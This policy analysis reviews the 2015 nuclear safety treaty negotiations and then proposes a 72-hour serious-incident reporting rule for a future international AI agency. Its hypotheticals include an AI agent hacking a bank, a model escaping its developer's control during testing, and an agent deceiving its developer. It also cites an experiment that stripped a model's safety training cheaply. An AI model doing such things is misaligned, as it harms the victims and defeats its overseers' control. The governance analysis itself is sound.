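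Even a slow amendment could have been useful. If the Swiss text had taken as long as the physical protection amendment, it would have taken effect around the end of 2025, and many of the reactors that were running in 2015 still are. The parties could also have adopted both a quick declaration and a slow amendment. American officials countered that a ratification campaign would distract governments from taking a full part in the reviews. Nasralla (2015), in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*, adds that some diplomats feared a tougher treaty would put off countries already reluctant to submit to peer review.

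Supporters of the amendment wanted a binding minimum for old plants. Switzerland, which had decided to give up nuclear power, called for continuous improvement at every reactor still running. A treaty duty would have made it harder for a government to treat upgrades as optional, and a neighbouring country could have cited it at a review meeting. It would also have outlasted the political mood of 2011, which had already begun to fade by that August. But the parties had no inspectors or penalties, so the duty would have depended on peer pressure.

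### The 2015 conference

According to the IAEA's summary report, a working group met eight times between July 2014 and February 2015 to prepare the diplomatic conference. Its chairman was Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and now head of the Agency. The group thought the conference should decide by consensus. This was probably decisive, because consensus gave every opponent a veto and set aside the two-thirds vote that Article 32 allows.

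The result of a vote would have been uncertain. Seventy states attended the conference on 9 February 2015, and adoption needed 52 votes, so 19 refusals or abstentions would have defeated the amendment. Hans Wanner, the head of ENSI, thought that forcing a vote would have been "counterproductive" even if Switzerland had won. Most of the votes in favour would have come from countries that had no nuclear plants or that, like France, already had similar rules. The United States, China and India could have declined to ratify.

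Grossi told the conference that a "two tiered, two speed" system would be a clear loss, and proposed a declaration instead. Every party present accepted it, and the IAEA circulated it nine days later as the *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015).

| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on parties that ratified it | Principles to guide the parties "as appropriate" |
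| New plants | Designers and builders "shall" aim to prevent accidents, mitigate their effects, and avoid releases that cause long-term contamination off the site | The aims are to prevent accidents, mitigate releases that could cause long-term contamination, and avoid releases that are early or large enough to need long-term protective measures |
| Existing plants | The same objectives "shall also be applied", to identify and carry out "appropriate" improvements | Regular safety assessments identify improvements "oriented to meet" the objective, and "reasonably practicable or achievable" ones follow "in a timely manner" |
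| IAEA standards | Not mentioned | National rules are to take them into account |
| Follow-up | The ordinary review | A special peer review in 2017, and coverage in national reports |

Wanner pointed out that the Declaration is in some ways more specific than the Swiss text about new plants. An early release, for example, is one that leaves the authorities too little time to evacuate or shelter people.

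The Declaration changed less for existing reactors. Article 6 of the treaty already required "all reasonably practicable improvements" to plants that needed them, and "as a matter of urgency", which is stronger than the Declaration's "in a timely manner". Article 14 already required safety assessments throughout a plant's life. The Declaration added a modern objective for those assessments and covers plants of any age, while Article 6 applies only to those that existed when the treaty took effect for the country concerned. But which improvements count as "reasonably practicable" depends on who judges the cost.

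Suppose an assessment of a 40-year-old reactor finds that a filtered vent and a core catcher would reduce contamination after a meltdown. The vent relieves pressure in the containment building while trapping much of the radioactive material. Under the Declaration, the operator would be expected to install the vent if the cost was reasonable, and could decline the core catcher as impracticable. Under the Swiss amendment, a government could well have reached the same result by arguing that only the vent was "appropriate", but it would have had to defend that decision as compliance with a treaty.

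The two sides described the result differently. Russia considered it a main achievement that the parties had avoided "splitting their ranks" (Berdennikov 2015, *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov, head of the Russian delegation*). Wanner called the result a success for Switzerland. Bloomberg quoted Wanner as conceding that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved", but in ENSI's English text the point is that it would not have been achieved without the major nuclear countries. The outcome did not strengthen any state's legal obligations, and Hibbs reports that the French regulator, which had supported the amendment, regarded it as a setback for that reason.

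### The European Union's binding version

Seven months before the conference, the EU had made a similar objective binding on its members in the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014). The directive requires national law to include the objective of preventing accidents and avoiding both early radioactive releases and releases so large that the authorities could not limit protective measures in area or time. Governments had until 15 August 2017 to put this into national law.

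The objective applies in full to installations that receive their first construction licence after 14 August 2014. For older installations, it is a "reference" for the timely implementation of "reasonably practicable" safety improvements. Even the EU therefore did not require old reactors to match new ones, and its test for them is nearly the same as the Vienna Declaration's.

The directive is stronger in other ways. It sets a cut-off date for which plants count as new, while the Declaration leaves "new" undefined. It also covers research reactors, fuel factories and stores for spent fuel. Operators must use the objective as a reference in the safety reviews they carry out every ten years. The members' regulators examine one another's work on a single technical topic at least every six years, starting in 2017. If an accident is serious enough to require protective measures for the public,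 the country must invite an international review without delay. The EU's Court of Justice can enforce this directive, as it can the one on radiation protection.

The EU could do this because its members had already given it the power to legislate. The Council can adopt a nuclear safety directive by qualified majority, and the directive then binds every member, including any that voted against it. Under the CNS, each country would have had to ratify the new duty separately. The EU's members also acted together in Vienna, and the German Environment Ministry said this contributed significantly to the conference's success.

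The European experience weakens the claim that a binding objective would force old reactors to close, since France's regulator is now considering whether some can run for more than 60 years. Ambiguity also seems not to have been the main obstacle to the Swiss amendment. From July 2014, the negotiators could have copied the EU's wording, which limited the duty to reasonably practicable improvements, into the treaty. They used very similar words in the Declaration but left out the legal obligation, so opponents probably objected mainly to the obligation itself.

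### Later review meetings

The parties also asked the IAEA to have its standards bodies consider the Declaration's technical content. The Commission on Safety Standards replied that the relevant Safety Requirements already reflected it. The Agency had been revising those requirements since the accident, so the Declaration endorsed changes that were already under way.

The parties first reviewed one another's use of the principles in 2017. *Report of the President of the Review Meeting* (Jammal, 2017) records that a majority stated that their national rules reflected the principles or would do so when they began a nuclear programme. Most of those with nuclear programmes neither had nor expected any problems. A few reported technical difficulties in applying the principles to their existing reactors and a lack of guidance on how to do it.

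Neither the Declaration nor any other text told regulators how much contamination was too much, or how much an operator should spend to prevent it. Some parties wanted the next meeting to give special attention to technical criteria for safety improvements. The meeting suggested that, in the meantime, countries needing guidance could turn to bilateral agreements and regional groups of regulators.

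The parties also disagreed about how much they should discuss the Declaration in future. They held three breakout sessions on this, and Jammal, the Canadian president of the meeting, suggested a small working group before they reached consensus. They reaffirmed that the principles should guide their actions and reports. Germany had proposed writing the Declaration into the guidance documents, presumably because it doubted that the Declaration would keep the parties' attention by itself.

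The pandemic prevented the meeting planned for 2020, so the parties held two reviews together in 2023 and again reaffirmed their commitment to the principles. The 2026 summary report covers the principles in one short paragraph, which mentions the 2023 reaffirmation and adds that national reports "confirmed continued alignment with these principles".

The 2026 paragraph is weaker evidence than the 2017 report, in which Jammal distinguished the majority of countries from a few and mentioned the difficulty with existing plants. The 2026 paragraph does not say how many countries had changed their rules, how many reactors they had improved, or whether the countries that reported difficulties in 2017 had overcome them. Nearly any country could describe itself as aligned with principles that apply "as appropriate".

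Many reactors became safer after 2011, but it is hard to attribute much of the improvement to the Declaration. Grossi told the 2015 conference that nearly all the parties with operating plants had already completed safety reassessments or committed to them. National regulators and the EU's stress tests had prompted much of that work before anyone drafted the Declaration.

### Guidance compared with amendment

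The proposals to amend the treaty had several aims, and the parties achieved some of them by other means.

| Aim of the proposed amendments | What the parties did instead |
|---|---|
| Publish national reports and questions | Since 2017, reports go online 90 days after the meeting unless the country objects; publishing questions is optional |
| End the confidentiality of debates | The parties opened some plenary sessions, but the country groups are still closed |
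| Refer to IAEA standards in the treaty | The guidance calls them a basis for a high level of safety, and national rules are to take them into account |
| Make outside reviews compulsory | The parties encourage them, and reports should include the results |
| Apply a modern safety objective to old plants | The Declaration does so without legal force |

Changes to the guidance were most effective at increasing openness. Switzerland had proposed a treaty obligation to publish national reports, and the parties made publication the normal practice within five years without any ratifications. Under the rule on naming participants, the 2026 summary also identifies the 13 parties that submitted no report. But progress has been uneven. By the 2017 meeting, only two parties had posted their questions and answers on the IAEA's website.

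Switzerland wanted a binding minimum for old reactors, which neither guidance nor a declaration could create. The amendment probably would not have created one where it was most needed either, because the countries most likely to ratify it had no reactors or already had similar duties in their own law, while the United States, Russia, China and India could have declined to ratify. Given those choices, Switzerland was right to accept a weak commitment from everyone in February 2015. The United States and Russia, with their large fleets of older reactors, are more responsible for its weakness.

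The Declaration already calls on each country to report the improvements it has identified for existing plants and its plans for making them. The parties could build on this by adopting guidance asking each country to list, for each reactor, the improvements that the operator or regulator rejected as impracticable, with the reason and the estimated cost. Reviewers could then compare how different countries treat similar reactors and ask why one installed a filtered vent that another considered too expensive. Adopting the guidance would not need 74 ratifications, although any single party could still block it.

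## Designing an AI agency that sets safety standards

In November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Others want an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Much of this discussion draws on the IAEA's safeguards, and less on its safety standards. The choice matters because a safeguards agency would count computer chips and inspect data centres, while a standards agency would write rules for national regulators to apply.

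### What leaders have asked for

Guterres called for talks on a global AI safety framework on 23 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that need it, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

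The next day Guterres told the Security Council that people trust nuclear energy, aviation and medicine because "we acted to hold their makers to account" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). In nuclear energy, it was mainly national regulators that held makers to account, not the IAEA.

Guterres asked for "credible and independent oversight" but did not specify who should provide it. He leaves office at the end of December, and as of 4 December the Security Council had still not agreed on a successor, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). His successor will have about 11 months of the proposed year left. The UN's second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* lists for May 2027 in New York, is an obvious occasion for negotiating.

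A year is very short compared with the IAEA's process, in which even a Safety Guide takes at least 28 months. But governments agreed on an accident notification treaty within months of Chernobyl, so a short text on one subject may be possible within a year.

In September, Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general, called for governments to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. Tonga nominated A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). She wanted the United States and China to reach an agreement on AI but did not name an institution. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is also a candidate, as Arab News' *Who are the candidates running for UN secretary-general?* (2026) notes.

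The rules on nuclear weapons mainly govern who may have them. Taken literally, A-Baki's proposal would create an agency that limits who may build powerful AI, rather than one that tells developers how to build it safely.

A UN framework might also have rivals. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which itself favours a UN-centred system. A French government commission had earlier suggested a world organisation to set binding standards for AI systems.

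### Three scholarly designs

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. It would grow in stages. National AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, would share their results. International summits would turn the institutes' best practice into common standards. The agency would then check whether companies had kept their published promises, and eventually it would try out audits of data centres.

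The main incentive in Belfield's proposal is access to chips. Under a separate agreement, participating states would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that met the agency's standards. They would give each chip an identity number and could check its location by timing its reply to a coded message. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly allows exports of nuclear material only to states that accept safeguards.

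Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different body in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It would certify countries instead of companies, and each certified country's regulator would supervise the developers there. Other countries would refuse goods whose production involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also withhold chips from those countries. Belfield compares this design with the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering.

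Seokki Cha's *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (2024) draws its lessons from the IAEA's work on nuclear safety. Cha argues for common international norms to reduce differences between national rules. Of the three designs, this one is closest to the IAEA's safety standards.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. The functions that researchers most often take from the IAEA include setting standards, applying safeguards, doing technical research and helping countries cooperate. The current proposals combine these functions in different ways:

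| Proposal | IAEA function it draws on | What would make states or companies comply |
|---|---|---|
| Guterres | Standards, and help in applying them | Not yet specified |
| A-Baki | Limits on weapons | An agreement between the United States and China |
| Belfield | Standards, safeguards and promotion | Access to advanced chips |
| Trager and colleagues | Standards, with checks on governments | Access to markets and chips |
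| Cha | Safety standards | National regulation based on common norms |

Belfield does not clearly distinguish safeguards from safety. The paper likens agreed methods of testing AI models to "IAEA safeguards for assessing nuclear safety" and describes the IAEA as monitoring power plants for safety and security. A reader who accepted the comparison would expect the new agency to have a power over safety that the IAEA has only in projects it assists.

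### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Critics have raised several objections to an "IAEA for AI" since politicians and companies first proposed the idea in 2023. One is that AI is hard to inspect because a trained model is a file that people can copy, unlike uranium, which is scarce and radioactive.

Belfield replies that training is a physical process even if the finished model is not physical. By 2030 the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item under nuclear export controls. A government could therefore notice a large training run and refuse to supply the chips for it.

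Monitoring the size of data centres works better for safeguards than for safety, because size does not reveal how a model behaves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. An inspector monitoring electricity use would not have detected this. But a safety standard can work without international inspectors, as the IAEA's reactor standards do when national regulators enforce them.

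Governments also disagree about the risk, though Belfield argues that the leading states largely agree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will supply evidence where scientists still disagree. Governments are paying more attention to AI. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about it at the UN General Assembly in 2026, compared with three in 2017.

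But governments that pay attention to AI risk may still disagree on what to do. The Otago Daily Times' *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* reports that US President Donald Trump has played down the risk. In September Trump had technology executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). States will not accept intrusive inspections for a danger they doubt, and they can't write a standard for acceptable risk without some agreement on what is acceptable. They could more easily agree to report accidents, since a government that expects few accidents should expect few reports.

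A third complaint is that the IAEA has already failed. Belfield replies that by most assessments it has been remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. The exchange is mostly about safeguards, so it provides little evidence for or against the safety standards.

Hatz reports that critics expect AI to develop faster than institutions can respond. This is the most serious objection for standards, and it is not among the three criticisms Belfield sets out to answer. Belfield assumes a new generation of leading models every one to two years, which would keep monitoring manageable. At that pace, one to three generations would appear in the time the IAEA takes to write a single Safety Guide, and the leading companies now release several models a year. An inspector who counts chips can cope with this pace better than a committee that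 has to describe dangerous behaviour in advance.

### A 72-hour rule for serious incidents

An AI agency could use the IAEA's methods to publish a standard such as this: "A developer shall report a serious AI incident to its national authority within 72 hours of learning of it. The authority shall forward the report to the agency." Unlike many IAEA requirements, this standard specifies who has to act, so a country could copy it into law without much redrafting.

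The hard part of the reporting rule is defining "serious". Press reports of AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, or about 22 a day, according to the World Internet Conference, which uses an OECD database. If the rule covered all of them, the agency would probably miss the few that mattered. A rule that covered 1 percent would produce about 80 reports a year, few enough for a small staff to read every one.

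Hatz describes a study by Ortega (2025) of incident reporting in nuclear power and aviation, which recommends that developers decide ahead of time which events to report. The agency could do this for everyone with a short list:

- a death or serious injury that an AI system caused or made possible
- the theft of a powerful model's weights, the numbers that someone needs to run a copy of it
- a model that acts outside its developer's control
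- an AI agent that breaks into someone else's computer system

An interviewer in Bridgetown asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether an AI company should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and she said yes. The same case shows a gap in the reporting rule. If an agent made in California broke into the bank and the bank noticed first, the developer's 72 hours would not start until the developer learned of the break-in. A bank that stayed silent to protect its reputation could therefore delay the report indefinitely. A better rule would also require the bank to tell its own regulator, which would then alert the developer.

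### As a condition of shared computing

Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would fund the pools to give every country a basic level of computing power. A pool's operator could require users to follow the 72-hour rule, much as an IAEA assistance agreement applies the safety standards to equipment the Agency supplies.

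The condition would bind the universities, companies and ministries that used the pool. They would comply because the operator could suspend their accounts, which is far more practical than asking a hospital to return a radiotherapy machine. The operator could restore access as soon as the user filed the missing report.

The contract would need to specify which work its condition covers. A start-up might adapt a model on a Caribbean pool and then run it on its own servers, and the model might break into the bank from there. If the condition covered only work done on the pool, the start-up would not have to report the break-in. An IAEA assistance agreement leaves a similar gap when a hospital buys a second machine privately. The pool's operator could close this gap in its own contract by applying the condition to any model that a user trained or adapted on the pool, wherever it ran later.

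A bigger weakness is that the leading developers would not need the pools. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 percent, leaving roughly 10 percent for everyone else. The rule would therefore cover many users with modest systems but not the companies with the most powerful ones.

Strict conditions could also drive users away. Gomes argues that when governments restrict access to AI without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or models they can download and run themselves. A pool is a supervised alternative, and requiring its users to report rare accidents is a light condition. But an operator that added long audits and approvals might lose the users whose reports it most wanted.

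Belfield's chip agreement would give the rule much more force, because a government that did not enforce it could lose access to advanced chips. The agreement would work best against countries that import all their chips and worst against the United States, which controls part of the supply chain and is home to many of the leading developers. The other chip-producing countries Belfield lists (Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) are unlikely to cut off the United States over a late report about a bank.

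### In rules that other bodies enforce

Bank supervisors, medical regulators and government purchasing offices could copy an AI standard into rules they already enforce, as aviation and shipping bodies did with the IAEA's transport standards. For example, a central bank could let banks buy AI agents only from developers that agree by contract to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Regulation would then bind the banks, and their contracts would bind the developers.

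allAfrica reports that in Bridgetown, Mottley wanted every sale of an AI model to include the buyer's right to cut it off in an emergency. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued there that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. The same contracts or market rules could also include a reporting duty.

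Developers would comply to keep their customers, and existing bank inspectors could check the contracts. Barbados alone may be too small a market to impose terms on a large developer. A clause that all Caribbean central banks used, or that UN agencies put into their own purchase contracts, would be harder to refuse.

Belfield points out that developers would rather not provide slightly different information in a dozen ways, so they have a reason to want one version of the rule. But AI has no template like the UN Model Regulations for dangerous goods. Without one, a bank supervisor and a hospital regulator would probably define "incident" differently, and a developer might have to report one fault in a shared model several times on different forms.

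Rules for buyers would also miss incidents that happen before a sale. If a model escaped its developer's control during testing, no bank or hospital would have a contract for it yet. These may be the incidents other developers most need to hear about, since they could be about to run similar tests.

### Through national law

Some governments have set their own deadlines for reporting AI safety incidents without waiting for an agency. From 1 January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the European Union, a 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending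 on the harm, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Suppose a developer confirms at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027 that hackers have stolen its model and used it to injure people, and that the theft meets all the definitions. Without an imminent danger, its deadlines would be:

| Rule | Latest report |
|---|---|
| New York | Thursday 7 January, 9 a.m. |
| EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | Saturday 9 January |
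| California | Tuesday 19 January |

Once the developer has told New York, it gains little by waiting another 12 days to tell California. The strictest deadline can therefore become the norm for companies that operate in several places, even if no other government adopts it.

An international standard would add most by widening the list of incidents that developers must report, since New York already has a 72-hour deadline. California's law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and it defines a "catastrophic risk" as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer would probably not have to report an agent that broke into a Barbadian bank and stole $10 million, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. New York built its law on California's framework, so it probably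 has much the same gap.

Domestic laws bind companies directly and carry penalties. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the law covers, so fear of bad publicity may deter companies more than the fine does. California also protects whistleblowers, which helps with inspection because an employee may know about an incident that no outsider could find in a data centre.

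As with the IAEA standards, small regulators would probably be the most willing to copy the rule, while governments with large AI industries would keep their own. The 72-hour rule would bind nobody in a country with no AI developers, so such a country would do better to place the duty on the banks, hospitals and ministries that use AI. A later legislature could repeal the law, and the US Congress could override the state laws.

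### Through a treaty with peer review

Governments could instead sign a treaty requiring each to impose the 72-hour rule, forward the reports and explain its record at regular meetings. The treaty would bind only states, so each would still need a law to bind its developers. As under the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS), a government would comply mainly because other governments would question its record.

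Unlike their nuclear counterparts, who lack agreed measures of performance, the reviewers could easily measure whether developers met the reporting deadline. Each country could publish how many incidents its developers reported, what share of the reports arrived within 72 hours and how long the slowest took. Reviewers would have to interpret the number of incidents carefully, because a country with an honest reporting system may appear more dangerous than one whose companies hide their accidents. They could compare each country's reports with incidents that journalists or victims had made public, and ask about any that were missing.

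The CNS's three-year review cycle is too slow for AI. Yearly meetings would be better, but they would strain small governments. An AI agency could review the few countries with leading developers every year and the rest less often.

The negotiators should also keep the reporting deadline and the list of reportable incidents out of the treaty's main text. The CNS parties have found their guidance far easier to revise than the treaty itself. An AI treaty could require "prompt" reports and let the annual meeting define "prompt" in an annex.

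The treaty would fail if the countries that mattered stayed out. Belfield thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger over chip export controls and Western fears of espionage. Its members could still share reports with each other, but they would learn little about accidents in Chinese laboratories. Even members might withhold reports of incidents that exposed weaknesses in their cyber defences, and a consensus rule would let any of them block criticism.

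| Route | Who would be bound | What would make them comply | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing | Users of the pool | Loss of access | Leading developers do not use it |
| Rules that others enforce | Buyers, and developers through contracts | Loss of customers | Definitions differ, and unsold models escape |
| National law | Developers or users in that country | Fines, publicity and whistleblowers | Narrow definitions, or repeal |
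| Treaty with peer review | States that join | Questions from other governments | Leading AI states stay out or say little |

### Existing schemes that resemble the CNS

A CNS review consists mainly of compulsory national reports, written questions from other governments, and a return to the same issues at the next meeting. Several AI schemes in operation have one or two of these parts, but none has all three.

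The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI is, on paper, the closest AI equivalent to reporting under the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists it among international efforts. Each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so they may include little about incidents such as an AI agent breaking into a bank's computer systems. The convention also lets states exclude national security. It does not provide for a round of written questions like the one under the CNS, though the conference could create one.

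UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, asks its members to report on how they apply its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and it helps countries assess whether they are ready to apply it. This is closer to the self-assessment before an IRRS mission than to a review by other governments.

The G7 has a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD publishes companies' reports on how they follow it. Companies, rather than states, submit these reports, and they do so voluntarily. Readers can compare the reports, but no company has to answer another's questions. The OECD's database of AI incidents relies on news stories, so it can't include an accident that a developer has kept secret.

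The AI safety institutes are closer to the expert exchanges behind the CNS. Some have agreed to test models together and swap staff. Belfield also suggests a permanent secretariat for the AI summits to follow up on companies' promises between meetings. If the secretariat published a list of the companies that had kept their promises, much as parties that submit no report are now named under the CNS, this would put modest peer pressure on companies.

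### Few developers and new regulators

Belfield expects international rules for the most advanced AI to concern only 5 to 10 very large companies. A reporting standard for them could be easier to run than the nuclear standards, which have to suit hundreds of reactors and many thousands of hospitals, because a few national authorities could receive nearly all the important reports. But the United States and China would have great influence over whether the standard works, since most of those companies would be outside it if the two countries did not take part.

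Private companies know far more about their models than any government does. An agency would have to consult them when writing the list of incidents, but it should expect them to argue for a short one. AI has fewer companies and less experienced officials than nuclear power does, so developers could easily have more influence on the agency's standards than nuclear operators have on IAEA guides.

Developers also have reason to fear reporting incidents, because a company that admits within 72 hours that its agent robbed a bank may see the admission quoted in a lawsuit. Governments could keep the first report confidential and bar its use in court, then require a public account once the facts were clearer. Victims might object to the delay, but a company is more likely to report an incident that outsiders have not noticed if it faces no immediate penalty for doing so.

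Many countries have nobody to receive an incident report. According to Guterres, 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 were taking part in a discussion on AI for the first time. Even the experienced British institute has stated that its tests cannot certify a model as safe, Scholefield and colleagues note. An incident standard demands less of a regulator than a licensing system would, because officials respond to incidents and do not have to predict how a model will behave. Small countries could also share one reporting office, which would need weekend staff to meet a 72-hour deadline.

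### Keeping the standard current

A 72-hour deadline could last for decades, but the rest of the standard might go out of date within months. The definition of a "powerful" model is likely to be one problem. Many proposals base it on the number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, while a 2023 American executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international agreements with thresholds as low as 10²¹.

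Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Suppose the amount they need halves every year. After *t* months, a threshold that started at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to

10²⁶ ÷ 2^(t/12)

to cover models with the same abilities. After 40 months, the upper end of the IAEA's minimum drafting time for a guide, that would be about 10²⁵ FLOP. The original threshold would be ten times too high on the day the agency published it.

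Researchers have proposed much faster revisions. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty whose parties would meet at least once a year to review the threshold, and a paper that recommends changes as often as "every couple of months". The EU and the United States both delegated such updates to officials instead of amending the law each time.

An AI agency could divide its incident-reporting standard into two parts. Member states would agree on the duty to report, the deadline and who must comply, and would rarely change these. A technical committee would keep the list of reportable incidents and any computing threshold, and could revise them every six months unless a set number of states objected. This would give small countries little time to study each change, so the agency should send them a translated draft with a short explanation of what it would require. A country with constitutional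 objections to automatic updates could adopt each new list itself.

The incident list could also omit a computing threshold for most harms. If an AI agent breaks into a bank, the bank's losses are the same whether the model took 10²³ or 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A threshold makes more sense for the theft of a model, because the theft may not have harmed anyone yet and the authorities need a way to judge how dangerous the stolen copy could be.
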